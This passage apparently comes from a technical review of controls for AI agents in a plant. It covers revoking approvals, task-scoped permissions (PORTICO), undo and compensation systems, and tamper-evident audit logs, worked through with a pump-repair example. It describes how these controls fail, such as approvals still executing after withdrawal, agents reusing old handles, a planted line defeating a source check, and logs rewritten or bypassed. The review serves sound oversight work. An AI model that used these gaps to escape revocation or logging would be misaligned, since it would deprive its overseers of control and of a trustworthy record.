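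The test closest to revocation used a third framework, Agno, with simulated bank transfers. A person approved a transfer, then sent a message that told the agent to continue but withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. Agno executed the first transfer before the model read the message. This happened in all four cases in which the person had initially approved a transfer. The researchers saw the same result with all three models, although they had to adapt the procedure for two of them.

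The withdrawal was in the conversation, but the approval was a separate object, still pending in the framework, and nothing had cancelled it. For the same reason, typing "ignore that, it was a loose sensor" to the pump agent may not stop a purchase that somebody has already confirmed. The plant needs a control that cancels the pending call itself.

Agno also failed to recheck a condition. The person had approved a transfer only if a certain reserve would remain in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, and Agno made the transfer anyway, again in all four approved cases with each model. A plant would face the same problem if an engineer approved a speed change on condition that the downstream tank was full, and the tank emptied before the command went out.

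Some companies build their approval steps in n8n, a tool for connecting programs into automated workflows. Deng and colleagues selected 100 workflows with approval steps they could interpret from an archive of 5,606 public workflows. Of these, 59 allowed a fair comparison between "Approve" and "Reject". After a rejection, 55 worked correctly and 4 continued anyway (6.8%, 95% confidence interval 2.7% to 16.2%).

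Three of the four did not check which button the person had pressed. They sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path wrote "Approved" into the status field, and changing that word to "Pending" fixed it. All four had passed a simpler test for an approval step, so an inspector who saw the button would have found nothing wrong.

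Deng and colleagues chose situations they expected to be difficult, and they don't present the percentages as estimates of how often such failures occur in practice. All effects took place in copies of databases or in intercepted services. Most of the tests concern a decision made before the action starts. The Agno withdrawal is the closest to a late stop, but the transfer hadn't begun when the person changed their mind.

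### Tests of permissions that end with a subtask

People can't revoke permissions they have forgotten. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested PORTICO, a system that automatically removes a permission once the reason for it has gone. PORTICO controls coding agents, which read and edit program files. An agent starts with access to a few files and can request others that the task's written rules allow. Each grant comes with a handle, an identifier that works only for that file, that kind of action and that grant. When the subtask ends, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and refuses any later attempt to use it.

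PORTICO treats a subtask as ended when it receives a result from a test it launched, a signal from the program managing the work, or a decision by an authenticated person. It ignores the agent's own claim to be finished. In the pump example, the agent might have permission to change the speed only until the engineer entered her verdict on the alarm.

To isolate the effect of revoking permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B.

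| Attempt after the subtask had ended | Permission removed | Permission kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 0 of 10 succeeded | 10 of 10 |
| Writing through an old handle, in a fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A live model told to reuse an old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Both versions allowed every legitimate use before the subtask ended. The results are so clear-cut partly because the tests check whether the software follows its own rule. In the scripted writes and the live-model cases, the setup directed the agent to misuse an old permission, so the numbers don't show how often an agent would do so on its own. The live-model cases covered file changes, version-control changes and network traffic, with two cases of each.

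Santos-Grueiro also tested whether hiding unavailable options from the agent helps when the software would refuse them anyway. In one set of 20 runs, the agent made 67 forbidden attempts with a narrow list of options and 84 with a broad one. In a smaller check, it made more attempts with the narrow list (48) than with the broad one (39). The software blocked every attempt in both tests, so a plant should work on making the software refuse forbidden actions before it works on hiding them.

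PORTICO handled one request at a time, so no revocation arrived while a call was running. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system running several calls at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect. Otherwise, revocation would stop new requests but not those the system had already let through.

### Whether tight revocation interrupts legitimate work

An agent that loses its permissions too early may abandon a useful job halfway. In a plant, that could leave a machine dismantled and its parts on order, with nobody assigned to finish. The agent may also be unable to clean up after itself.

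The PORTICO tests give this objection some support. In one group of 42 combinations of task and model, based on real software projects, agents completed all 42 when they kept their permissions and 31 when PORTICO removed them. The 11 failures came from rules that ended a permission too soon or gave no way to get it back, and from models that didn't request a new one. When PORTICO removed permissions, no agent went outside its permitted scope, whether or not it completed the task. Santos-Grueiro argues that an unfinished task is visible, whereas a leftover permission isn't. That argument is stronger for a code change, which can wait, than for a cooling pump, which may not be able to.

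Other results suggest that removal does less harm. Qwen3-Coder completed every task in a subset of 14 real-project tasks, with or without removal. In a check of three tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also completed all three either way, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one either way. Three tasks are too few to show that stronger models avoid the problem, but they may well be good at asking for a new permission.

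In a wider comparison, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed, broader list of permissions. But agents also started with fewer permissions under PORTICO, so removing permissions explains only part of the difference.

Deng and colleagues tested whether an agent that respects a rejection also stops doing permitted work. They ran 72 pairs of cases in which something pushed the agent to go ahead, such as an urgent delivery or an earlier, broader consent. The models refused the forbidden action in all 72 rejected cases and still completed the related work the person had allowed.

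Under Mandato's age limit, an agent would have to stop if the network between a proxy and the source of revocations failed for longer than the limit, even if nobody had revoked anything. A plant could set a short limit for purchases and machine commands and a longer one for notes on a work order, if its proxies allowed different limits for different tools.

The failures in the PORTICO tests suggest that an agent needs a clear way to regain a permission, through an event it can't invent. A plant could also treat clean-up as a separate permission. When the manager stops the pump agent, she could revoke its authority to open orders, buy parts and change speeds, but let it release reservation R-17 and withdraw one numbered seal request during the next 10 minutes. A person would still have to check and reset the pump's speed. If the manager suspects that an outsider has taken control of the agent,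 she should revoke all its permissions and leave the clean-up to the planner.

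## Experiments on agents that must undo or repair their actions

An agent that keeps permission to undo or repair its actions still has to do so correctly. Researchers have begun to test whether agents can, using simulated shops, offices and cloud services and tasks such as renewing subscriptions and booking flights. These tasks can go wrong in much the same ways as the pump order.

### Success with and without a fault

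*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. The main study used 12 business tasks, such as sending a wire transfer or paging an engineer. In the faulty run, the system receiving the request made the change, but the connection dropped before the confirmation came back. The pump agent's seal request could lose its acknowledgement in the same way. The study ran each task 20 times with every combination of two models, two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, producing 2,880 pairs of runs.

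Running the tasks in pairs separates an agent that can't do the job from one that can't recover. Suppose an agent completes 8 of 10 jobs when nothing goes wrong, and 4 of those 8 when the reply gets lost. Counted over all 10 jobs, its success rate under faults is 40%, but that figure includes 2 jobs it couldn't have done anyway. The conditional recovery rate leaves them out and is 4/8, or 50%. If Cᵢ is 1 when the agent succeeds without a fault in pair i, and Fᵢ is 1 when it succeeds with one, then

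conditional recovery = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

When there was no fault, agents succeeded in 2,406 of the study's 2,880 pairs (83.54%). They recovered from the lost acknowledgement in 1,124 of those pairs (46.72%). A run counted as a recovery only if the agent reached the goal with no missing or duplicated effects. An agent that ordered two seals instead of one would therefore fail, even though the repair could go ahead.

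The simplest recovery method, naive retry, sends the same call again up to three times. It produced a duplicate in 512 of 960 trials (53.33%). Sah and colleagues deliberately lost a reply in every trial, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use. If a plant's agents sent 20,000 requests a year and 1 in 1,000 lost its reply, naive retry would create about 11 duplicates at the benchmark's rate.

### Keys work where the receiver honours them

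The other two methods were retrying with an idempotency key and keeping a local journal of attempted changes.

| Method | Conditional recovery | Trials with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Retry with a local journal | 43.89% | 51.67% |

Only three of the 12 services recognised the keys. On those three, agents with keys always recovered and never created a duplicate. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for the subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for the wire transfer. On the third service, naive retry had already achieved 100% recovery. Three more services prevented duplicates in other ways, such as a database that blocked repeated changes. All 436 duplicates occurred on the remaining six services, which ignored the keys.

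Overall, keys raised conditional recovery by 10.72 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 24.23 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Repeating a task 20 times improves the estimate for that task but does little to show how keys would affect other tasks, and only 12 tasks were tested. The average also depends on how many of the chosen services support keys. A plant would learn more by checking whether its own purchasing system supports them.

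The journal hardly helped because it recorded only what the agent had tried, and the agent needed information about what the other system had done. The journal came from EvoUndo, an earlier system by the same researchers. They tested it without compensations or a way to query the other system, so its score doesn't reflect what the full EvoUndo system can do.

The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Sah and colleagues repeated the test with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Without faults, these completed 80.69% and 77.71% of the runs. With naive retry, they recovered in 21.08% and 21.89% of the cases they could complete without faults, about half the rate of the small models, and created duplicates in 65.62% and 51.25% of trials. Keys again helped by about 12 points, but the difference again fell just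 short of significance (adjusted p = 0.053).

Changing the services made far more difference. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys, the newer models recovered in 741 of 762 cases (97.24%), with no duplicates in 960 trials. Of the 21 failures, 17 happened before the model had called any tool. In the other 4, the service correctly suppressed the duplicate, but the model made an unusable call later in the task. With lost acknowledgements, a plant would therefore probably gain more from a vendor that adds key support than from a better model.

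The software could also mistake a new request for a repeat, because it derived each key from the task, the tool and the inputs, so two identical calls within one task got the same key. If the pump agent reserved its 2 bearings in two calls for 1 bearing each, the store would treat the second call as a repeat and leave only 1 reserved. Adding a line number to each request would avoid this. The services kept the keys only in memory, and Sah and colleagues did not test what happens when a service restarts.

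### Before, during or after the change

When an acknowledgement is lost, the change has already been made. Sah and colleagues used the newer models to compare faults at three different moments, on four tasks that each involve several changes. They added a fourth method, in which the agent checks before retrying whether the change has already happened.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during it | Fault after it |
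|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If the fault occurs before anything has changed, retrying works about as well as any other approach. A half-finished change is much harder to repair. Checking before retrying worked in only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment in which the agent found the new service already running and moved the traffic to it. In the version-control task, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. In the storage task, the check couldn't detect a partial upload, and in the database task, a half-created table didn't match the catalogue.

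The pump agent could end up in a similar position if it crashed after reserving one of the two bearings. A key on each call would prevent a repeated call from reserving more, but it wouldn't complete the pair or release the first bearing. To do either, the agent needs to be able to see the partial reservation and have permission to change it.

In a further 960 pairs with lost acknowledgements, agents that checked first recovered every time on the 11 tasks that agents could complete when no fault occurred. The test's design partly explains this result. On 7 of the 11 tasks, the agent could not see whether the change had gone through, so it did not retry. This was always the right choice in this test because the fault always came after the change, but if a request had never arrived, the same rule would have left the job undone.

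UndoBench mainly tests whether agents can finish a job safely after a fault, and hardly tests whether they can undo a job. Sah and colleagues left out sagas because the agents had no registered compensations, and did not inject faults during a compensation.

### Undoing completed steps after a failure

Researchers had argued for giving language-model agents an undo function at least since GoEX, a 2024 paper by Patil and colleagues. Later systems worked out how to provide one. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied the saga to groups of agents that plan and carry out a task together. In their travel example, the system works as follows:

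1. A language model drafts an itinerary, and the user approves it.
2. The software turns the itinerary into a sequence of bookings and pairs each with a cancellation.
3. It stores the inputs, results and dependencies of each step outside the model's own context, which is the text the model can take into account at one time.
4. Separate checking agents, each with only a little text to read, compare the results with the user's constraints.
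5. If a booking or a check fails, the software uses the stored dependencies to find which earlier bookings to cancel. The model then replans the affected part of the trip.

The separate record exists because models lose track of what has already happened. In one of Chang and Geng's tests from March 2025, a driver had reached an airport by 12:40 to collect two wedding guests. At 1:00, the researchers announced a traffic accident, and the model DeepSeek R1 produced a new schedule in which the driver set out for the airport at 1:05. An agent that similarly forgot it had lowered the pump's speed would have no reason to restore it.

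Chang and Geng state that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly. Their evidence is four planning problems, discussed as worked cases without success rates. The problems are timetables for a dinner and a wedding, so no compensating action had to cancel an actual booking. These cases support keeping a record outside the model more strongly than they support the rollback.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, took more of the recovery out of the model's hands. RAC is an add-on for existing agent frameworks that writes every tool call to a log before running it and records the result afterwards. When a call fails, RAC goes through up to four stages:

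1. If the error looks temporary, it repeats the call after a wait.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If there is none, or the alternative fails too, it rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates every completed step, with dependent steps first.
4. It tells the agent what failed and what it has undone, and the agent continues from there.

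To compensate a step, RAC must identify the tool that reverses it. A developer can specify this tool in the agent's settings, or the publisher of the original tool can name it in that tool's description under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), using an annotation called "x-compensation-tool". The protocol's four standard hints don't include this information. If neither the developer nor the publisher has specified a reversing tool, RAC uses a language model to identify one, as it did in most of the tests.

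Perera and colleagues ran each problem three times, mostly with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hardest problem was booking unrelated flights for three people when the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC left no bookings behind in 2 of 3 runs and SagaLLM in 1 of 3, while ordinary agents failed every time. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the failures show that a log and a list of compensations don't guarantee a clean rollback.

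The comparison with SagaLLM is also weaker than it appears. Perera and colleagues couldn't get the published code to run and received no reply from its authors, so they repaired it themselves. In one additional run without limits, this version replanned 10 times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. A plant would need a cap on compensations, because each one could be a message to a storekeeper or a supplier.

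Some of the success rates also overstate how many tasks were completed. In the telephone-support part of one benchmark, SagaLLM had a 100% success rate but completed only 2% of the tasks, because handing a customer to a person counted as success. RAC had a 99% success rate and completed 99% of the tasks.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error for every such tool would interfere with harmless ones, such as a command that prints text. The rule could be dangerous for the pump. If nobody had listed "set speed to 100%" as the compensation for "set speed to 80%", and the language model didn't suggest it, RAC would finish its rollback with the pump still running at 80%. A safer rule for a plant would be to treat a tool as free of side effects only if someone has declared it read-only,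 and to report any other missing compensation to a person.

### Holding effects back until the job is settled

A compensation can't recall an email, so some systems delay such actions until the rest of the job is certain. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, divide effects by whether someone can reverse them and whether the software can postpone them. Each tool gets an adapter, a short piece of code that states what the tool touches, which class its effects belong to and how to compensate them. A job then runs like this:

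1. Reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, take effect at once. Atomix holds back irreversible ones and tells the agent that they are queued.
2. When the agent's calls have all returned, the program directing the agents seals the job, so that nobody can add further actions to it.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier job can still change anything that this job has read or altered.
4. If all is well, it commits the job and releases the queued actions. If something has failed, or if another job has changed information that this one relied on, Atomix discards the queue and compensates the reversible actions in reverse order.

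Mohammadi and colleagues tested the holding mechanism with a job that ended in an email. They made the job fail in five ways, 100 times each, and counted the emails that went out anyway. Atomix sent none, an ordinary saga sent 400, and restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint and running it again sent 200. Atomix also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out, so it wasn't simply blocking every email. A version of Try-Confirm/Cancel (TCC) sent no unwanted emails either, but it needed about 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

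These results depend on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the emails the wrong label, Atomix sent 300 of the 500. Whoever writes the adapter for a purchasing system therefore decides whether an order for seals waits for confirmation or goes straight to the supplier.

Atomix had less of an advantage in ordinary recovery. On simulated customer-service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Checkpoint replay finished 16, effectively the same, and the other methods finished between 0% and 7%. The model was GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, and the 30% fault rate is a stress test rather than an estimate of real conditions.

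Atomix is difficult to apply to long jobs such as the pump order. Delaying the seal purchase until the engineer has checked the sensor would keep the job open for 40 minutes. Any later job that used the same bearing record would have to wait to commit, much as it would behind a database lock. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend using Atomix for one phase of an agent's work and not for a whole long workflow. A plant could make the reservation in one short job and the purchase in another that starts after the engineer's check, but it would then need an ordinary compensation for the reservation.

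*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's changes to local files in a shadow copy that only the agent can see, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. Before anything becomes final, it checks the whole task, including which information led to which action. It then either applies the changes and releases the outbox, or discards both. After a crash, it resends an outside action only if it has evidence that the previous attempt did not go through.

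Most of Cordon's evaluation concerns preventing harm rather than undoing it. Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks, such as one in which a secret from a log file ends up in a message. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks target dangers that only become visible across several steps, which is what Cordon looks for, so its perfect score is less surprising. The test of undo was much smaller, covering five scripted mistakes. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks.

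A shadow copy works better for a file than for a reservation. Reserving 2 bearings is meant to show other planners that they are taken. If the reservation existed only in the agent's private copy, another job could claim the same bearings before Cordon applied the change. The pump's speed has no shadow copy, though a plant could try the new setting in a simulation first.

| System | Who supplies the compensation | When an effect becomes final | Evidence on undo or holding back |
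|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | The software, with a language model's help | After each step, though a later failure can trigger a compensation | Four planning problems, no success rates |
| RAC | A developer, the tool's publisher or a language model | After each tool call, though a later failure can trigger a compensation | Three runs per problem |
| Atomix | Whoever writes the tool's adapter | When the job commits, although others can see reversible effects earlier | Injected faults, and 500 emails that should not go out |
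| Cordon | The software, for local files only | When the whole task passes its check | Five scripted rollbacks |

### When restoring the old state erases later work

All four systems need information on which actions they can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes and gives draft labels to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What it covers | Tools in the draft |
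|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reading only | 333 |
| R1 | Changes that the agent can restore exactly | 31 |
| R2 | Changes that it can reverse or offset, with a small difference that the user accepts | 18 |
| R3 | By default, destructive changes inside a closed system | 39 |
| R4 | Sending content to outsiders, and any call the software doesn't recognise | 115 |

An action is in class R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The pump agent's seal request meets the last condition only until a supplier learns of it. An action's class can also depend on the inputs to a tool call, since the same database tool might read a table or delete it.

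To check the labels, the researchers sampled 150 tools. Sufi rated 148 of them, and 75 of his ratings (50.7%) matched the draft labels. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy, because neither set of labels is known to be correct. An AI system helped to write the draft, and Sufi made 139 of his ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the match rate for the whole list could be quite different.

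The direction of the disagreements may be more useful. In 67 of the 73 ratings that differed, Sufi put the tool in a higher class than the draft did, meaning it was harder to undo. The sample contained all 31 tools that the draft called exactly restorable, but Sufi gave that rating to only 2 tools in total. Part of the gap comes from how the two sets of ratings treat side effects such as notifications, which outsiders may have read. Engineers labelling a plant's tools would need to agree on how to treat side effects first, or they could easily give the same tool different classes.

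Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens if someone else makes a change between an agent's action and its reversal. In the file trials, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases another writer then edited it too. The researchers compared three ways to undo the agent's edit:

- Putting back the saved copy of the file restored the original text exactly, but it erased the other writer's work whenever there was any.
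- Putting back the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit protected the other writer, but it left the agent's edit in place if anyone had touched the file.
- A three-way merge compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it made no change and left the decision to someone else.

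The database trials gave a similar result. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table, which also deleted the user's row. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compared the final state with the initial one would have counted this as a perfect undo.

The same thing could happen to the pump order. Suppose the engineer writes "vibration sensor loose, tighten bracket" in the work order that the agent opened. If the agent undoes its first step by deleting the order, it also deletes her note, and the sensor may stay loose. Changing the order's status to "cancelled" keeps the note. Two speed settings can't be merged, so the agent has to check for a later command before it resets the pump.

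Even with a check like this, an operator could change the speed in the short time after the agent reads 80% and before it writes 100%. Waghmare and Sufi made all changes one after another, so they did not test this case. A controller could prevent the agent from overwriting the operator's change by accepting a conditional command, such as "set to 100% if the current setting is still 80%", and carrying out the comparison and the update as one step.

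Saving the earlier state before acting helps in only some cases. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded runs of other researchers' agents and found 59 cases in which an agent added text to a file. Only 15 met their conditions for relying on a saved copy. In a simulation, all 15 files returned to their exact earlier contents.

### From simulated services to a plant

The pump order differs from most of these tests because no tool failed. Atomix's email test is fairly similar, since one of its five kinds of failure was a final check vetoing the job. But that veto came before the job was final, whereas the engineer found the loose sensor after the work order, the reservation and the speed change had all taken effect. Cordon's tests with scripted mistakes and Waghmare and Sufi's trials undid successful actions, but only on files, databases and other software.

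Undoing an action can also take much longer in a plant. A 4-millisecond rollback finishes before anyone can react, but a technician may need 10 minutes to bring a bearing back, and another planner may act on the stock record in the meantime.

Reversing a command also doesn't always reverse its effect. Suppose the agent had stopped the pump instead of slowing it. A large motor may have to cool down before it can start again, so a start command might fail or be delayed. If the tank downstream has run dry, restarting the pump doesn't immediately restore the supply. UndoBench judges recovery by the final state of the software and a log of its changes. Judging recovery in a plant would also require reading the flow meter and the tank level, and counting the bearings on the shelf.

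An engineer could build such a test from a copy of the maintenance system and a pump that isn't in service. The agent would carry out its five steps, and the engineer would cut the connection before, during or after one of them. In half of the runs, a second person would reserve a bearing or change the speed before the cancellation. Five steps, three moments and the presence or absence of the second person give 30 combinations. The engineer would learn from a single reservation left behind which step still needs a person to check it, but passing all 30 once wouldn't prove that failures are rare.

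## What an audit record must contain, and how complete agents' logs are

An engineer who finds two bearings still reserved for a cancelled pump order needs to know which agent reserved them, on whose authority, and whether anyone has tried to release them. The stock record normally shows only the current state, so the rest has to come from an audit trail. Someone must decide in advance what that trail records, because details that were never saved cannot be recovered.

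### The record of a reservation and its release

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that the program running the agent, not the language model, should write the log. A model may misreport what it read or why it acted, while the program handles the actual calls and replies. The agent must also be unable to change the log afterwards.

As RAC does, the program could log each tool call before running it, then write a full entry when the reply arrives or the waiting time runs out. After a crash, a call with no full entry may or may not have gone out. The full entries for the reservation and its release might look like this, with invented identifiers and readings:

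| Field | Reservation | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 105, at 10:05:05 | 121, at 10:48:10 |
| Agent and model | Pump agent 2.3, model M version 5 | Pump agent 2.3, model M version 5 |
| Authority | Rule 7, version 3, set by the maintenance manager: up to 2 parts per order | Planner's instruction to cancel, entry 113 |
| Trigger | Alarm, entry 101: sensor V-4 read 9.2 mm/s, limit 7.1 mm/s | Planner's instruction, entry 113, after the engineer found V-4 loose, entry 112 |
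| Text given to the model | Stored copy 88 | Stored copy 93 |
| Action and exact arguments | Reserve: bearing B-20, quantity 2, main store, order W-881, idempotency key K-52 | Release: reservation R-17, quantity 2, idempotency key K-61 |
| Result | Confirmed as R-17; available stock went from 3 to 1 | Confirmed, R-17 closed; available stock went from 1 to 3 |
| Related records | Work order W-881 | Work order W-881, technician's booking T-9, seal request Q-30, speed command S-4 |
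| Action it reverses | None | Entry 105 |
| Reason codes | Trigger: alarm. Authority: standing rule | Trigger: person's request. Authority: person's approval. Cancellation: false reading. Outcome for R-17: released |
| Previous hash, own hash | 7c1e…, b204… | 09fd…, e5a8… |

Entry 105 can't include the technician's booking or the seal request, because the agent had not yet made either. Instead, every later entry has the work order's number, so a search for W-881 finds them all when the planner cancels. The log may be the only link between the speed command and the repair.

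The record must contain the exact arguments the program sent. A summary such as "reserved bearings for the pump" wouldn't show whether the agent asked for 2 or 20, and "high vibration" wouldn't identify sensor V-4. The record should also include the model's version, because a vendor may replace the model and the new version might react differently to the same alarm.

The program should take the source of a reading from the call that fetched it, not from text in the reply. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. They also recommend counting how often an agent has used each approval, because an agent that retries or restarts can use the same one several times, so an approval for one seal could be used for two.

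### Separate codes for separate questions

A single code of "sensor fault" on the pump order could mean that a sensor fault prompted the repair, or that it led to the cancellation. Four short lists avoid the confusion:

| Question | Codes | Who or what can assign them |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the action? | Alarm, schedule, person's request, agent's own finding | Software, if the event started the agent; otherwise the agent |
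| What authorised it? | Standing rule, person's approval, none found | Software, from the permission check |
| Why did someone cancel it? | False reading, duplicate, part unavailable, change of plan, authority withdrawn, other | Usually a person |
| How did each dependent resource end? | Released, withdrawn, returned, restored, used, kept, still open | Software, with a person's check for physical items |

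The pump order would get the codes "alarm", "standing rule" and "false reading", then an outcome for each resource: bearings released, technician released, seal withdrawn, speed restored. Combining the first three questions into one list would take 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 codes, compared with 13 on separate lists. Separate lists also let the manager count how many orders that began with an alarm and went ahead under a standing rule were based on false readings. If 30 in 100 were, she might require an engineer's confirmation before the agent buys anything.

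Software can safely assign "alarm" if the alarm itself started the agent. If the agent was already working through 20 alerts, the log shows which alerts it had received, but only the agent's account links one of them to the order. "False reading" depends on the engineer's inspection, but software could suggest "duplicate" if it finds another open order for the same pump. The store's software can confirm that R-17 is closed, but someone has to look at the shelf to confirm that a technician returned a bearing.

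Both people and models can choose a wrong code, so each code should be marked to show whether it is based on an event, a person's judgement or the agent's account. A reviewer can then count the three groups separately.

Some business software already requires a reason for cancelling work. IBM's *Cancellation reason* describes a screen for cancelling work orders with a mandatory reason code and a separate comments field. IBM doesn't name the product there, but it is probably Sterling Order Management, which handles customer orders, and not Maximo, because the related instructions in IBM's *Cancel work order* deal with service lines, deliveries and appointments. According to those instructions, if a user cancels an order after some services are finished and some products delivered, its status becomes "Completed" and the software cancels the remaining appointments. The reason code may then be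 the clearest sign that anyone cancelled the order. But it answers only one of the four questions, and a user in a hurry can pick the first code on the list.

### Making later changes visible

Anyone who can edit the log could change the reservation from 2 bearings to 1 after the event. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same string. Each entry's hash covers its own content and the hash before it:

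h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

The symbol || means joining the two pieces end to end. If someone alters entry 105, its content no longer matches h₁₀₅. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate h₁₀₅ and every later value, because each value depends on the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that adds a sequence number to each entry, so that its checker can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

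Someone with full control of the log could still recalculate every hash from entry 105 onwards and produce a valid chain. Only a copy of the latest hash, kept where that person can't alter it, would reveal the change. Deleting entries from the end also leaves a valid chain. To detect this, the agent memory system in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) stores the chain's length and last hash in a separate file, but the file is on the same machine as the log, so an intruder on that machine could alter both.

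A plant could send the latest hash to write-once storage run by another organisation. This would also help with a problem raised in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026): outsiders must still trust an operator who keeps the whole log on its own systems. The plant has to send hashes often enough, because if it sends them only at 10:00 and 11:00, someone could rewrite the entire record of the pump incident at 10:50 without contradicting either copy.

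Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a way to protect log entries made before an attacker takes over a machine. The attacker can't read those entries, or change or destroy them undetected. Kelsey outlined the mechanism in a mailing-list message quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*. The machine authenticates each record with a secret key, then uses a one-way function to derive the next key. If the machine deletes the old keys, an attacker who finds the current key can't recover the earlier ones.

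*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) deals with the problem of a log keeper who may be dishonest. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Checking a simple hash chain of a million entries could mean recalculating a million hashes. Crosby and Wallach instead arranged the hashes in a tree, which needs only about 20 levels for a million entries. Their software handled more than 1,750 events per second, far more than a plant's agents are likely to produce. The protection depends on auditors making the challenges.

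A chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. If a maintenance script changes the pump's speed directly and nothing writes an entry, the chain still passes every check. Kelsey warned similarly in his message that such logs work only if the machine writes truthful entries. A plant can reduce the risk by sending all calls through one proxy, as Mandato proposes, and by comparing the log with the controller's, the store's and the purchasing system's own histories. A speed change in the controller's history with no matching log entry would show that something had bypassed the log.

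People also need a way to correct mistakes without editing old entries. Suppose the planner mistakenly chose "duplicate" as the cancellation reason and notices the next day. She adds an entry that identifies entry 113, gives the old and new codes, and explains the change. Reports can then use the new code, and a reviewer can still see that everyone worked from the wrong one for a day. The same method works for a lost acknowledgement. The first entry records the result as "unknown", and a later one adds what the purchasing system confirmed.

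### How complete existing logs are

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures of how well a log covers an agent's actions. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all, even if only one field survives. Record fidelity is the average share of required fields present, taken over the actions that do appear:

coverage = logged relevant actions / all relevant actions

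fidelity = Σ (required fields present / required fields) / logged relevant actions

The agent's 5 steps and the 5 corrections make 10 relevant actions in the pump incident. Suppose the log lacks both speed commands because they went straight to the controller. Coverage is 8/10, or 80%. Suppose also that each entry should show the caller, the approval, the arguments and the result. Six entries have all four, but the other two, for the seal request and its withdrawal, lack the caller and the approval. Fidelity is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2/4) / 8 = 87.5%.

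An auditor needs both figures, because a log that gave only the caller for all 10 actions would have 100% coverage but 25% fidelity. Both figures give every action equal weight, so a missing speed command counts the same as a missing booking. To calculate coverage, the auditor also needs a full list of the actions taken, and has to build it from other systems' records because the log may be incomplete.

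Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field absent from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if the plant requires approval for purchases, a reviewer of this log couldn't tell whether the seal request broke the rule, even with more entries of the same kind.

Nian and colleagues did not calculate either measure for any existing system. They scanned six open-source agent projects for security weaknesses and reported 617 findings, of which 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but this evidence is indirect, since a program can check its inputs badly and still log them well. Some findings may also be false alarms. When they scanned another platform with a later version of the scanner, automatic sorting classed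 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

Nian and colleagues also tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible for a work order. However, its records don't fully show who delegated a task to the agent. The researchers developed all the tools behind their evidence and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen it.

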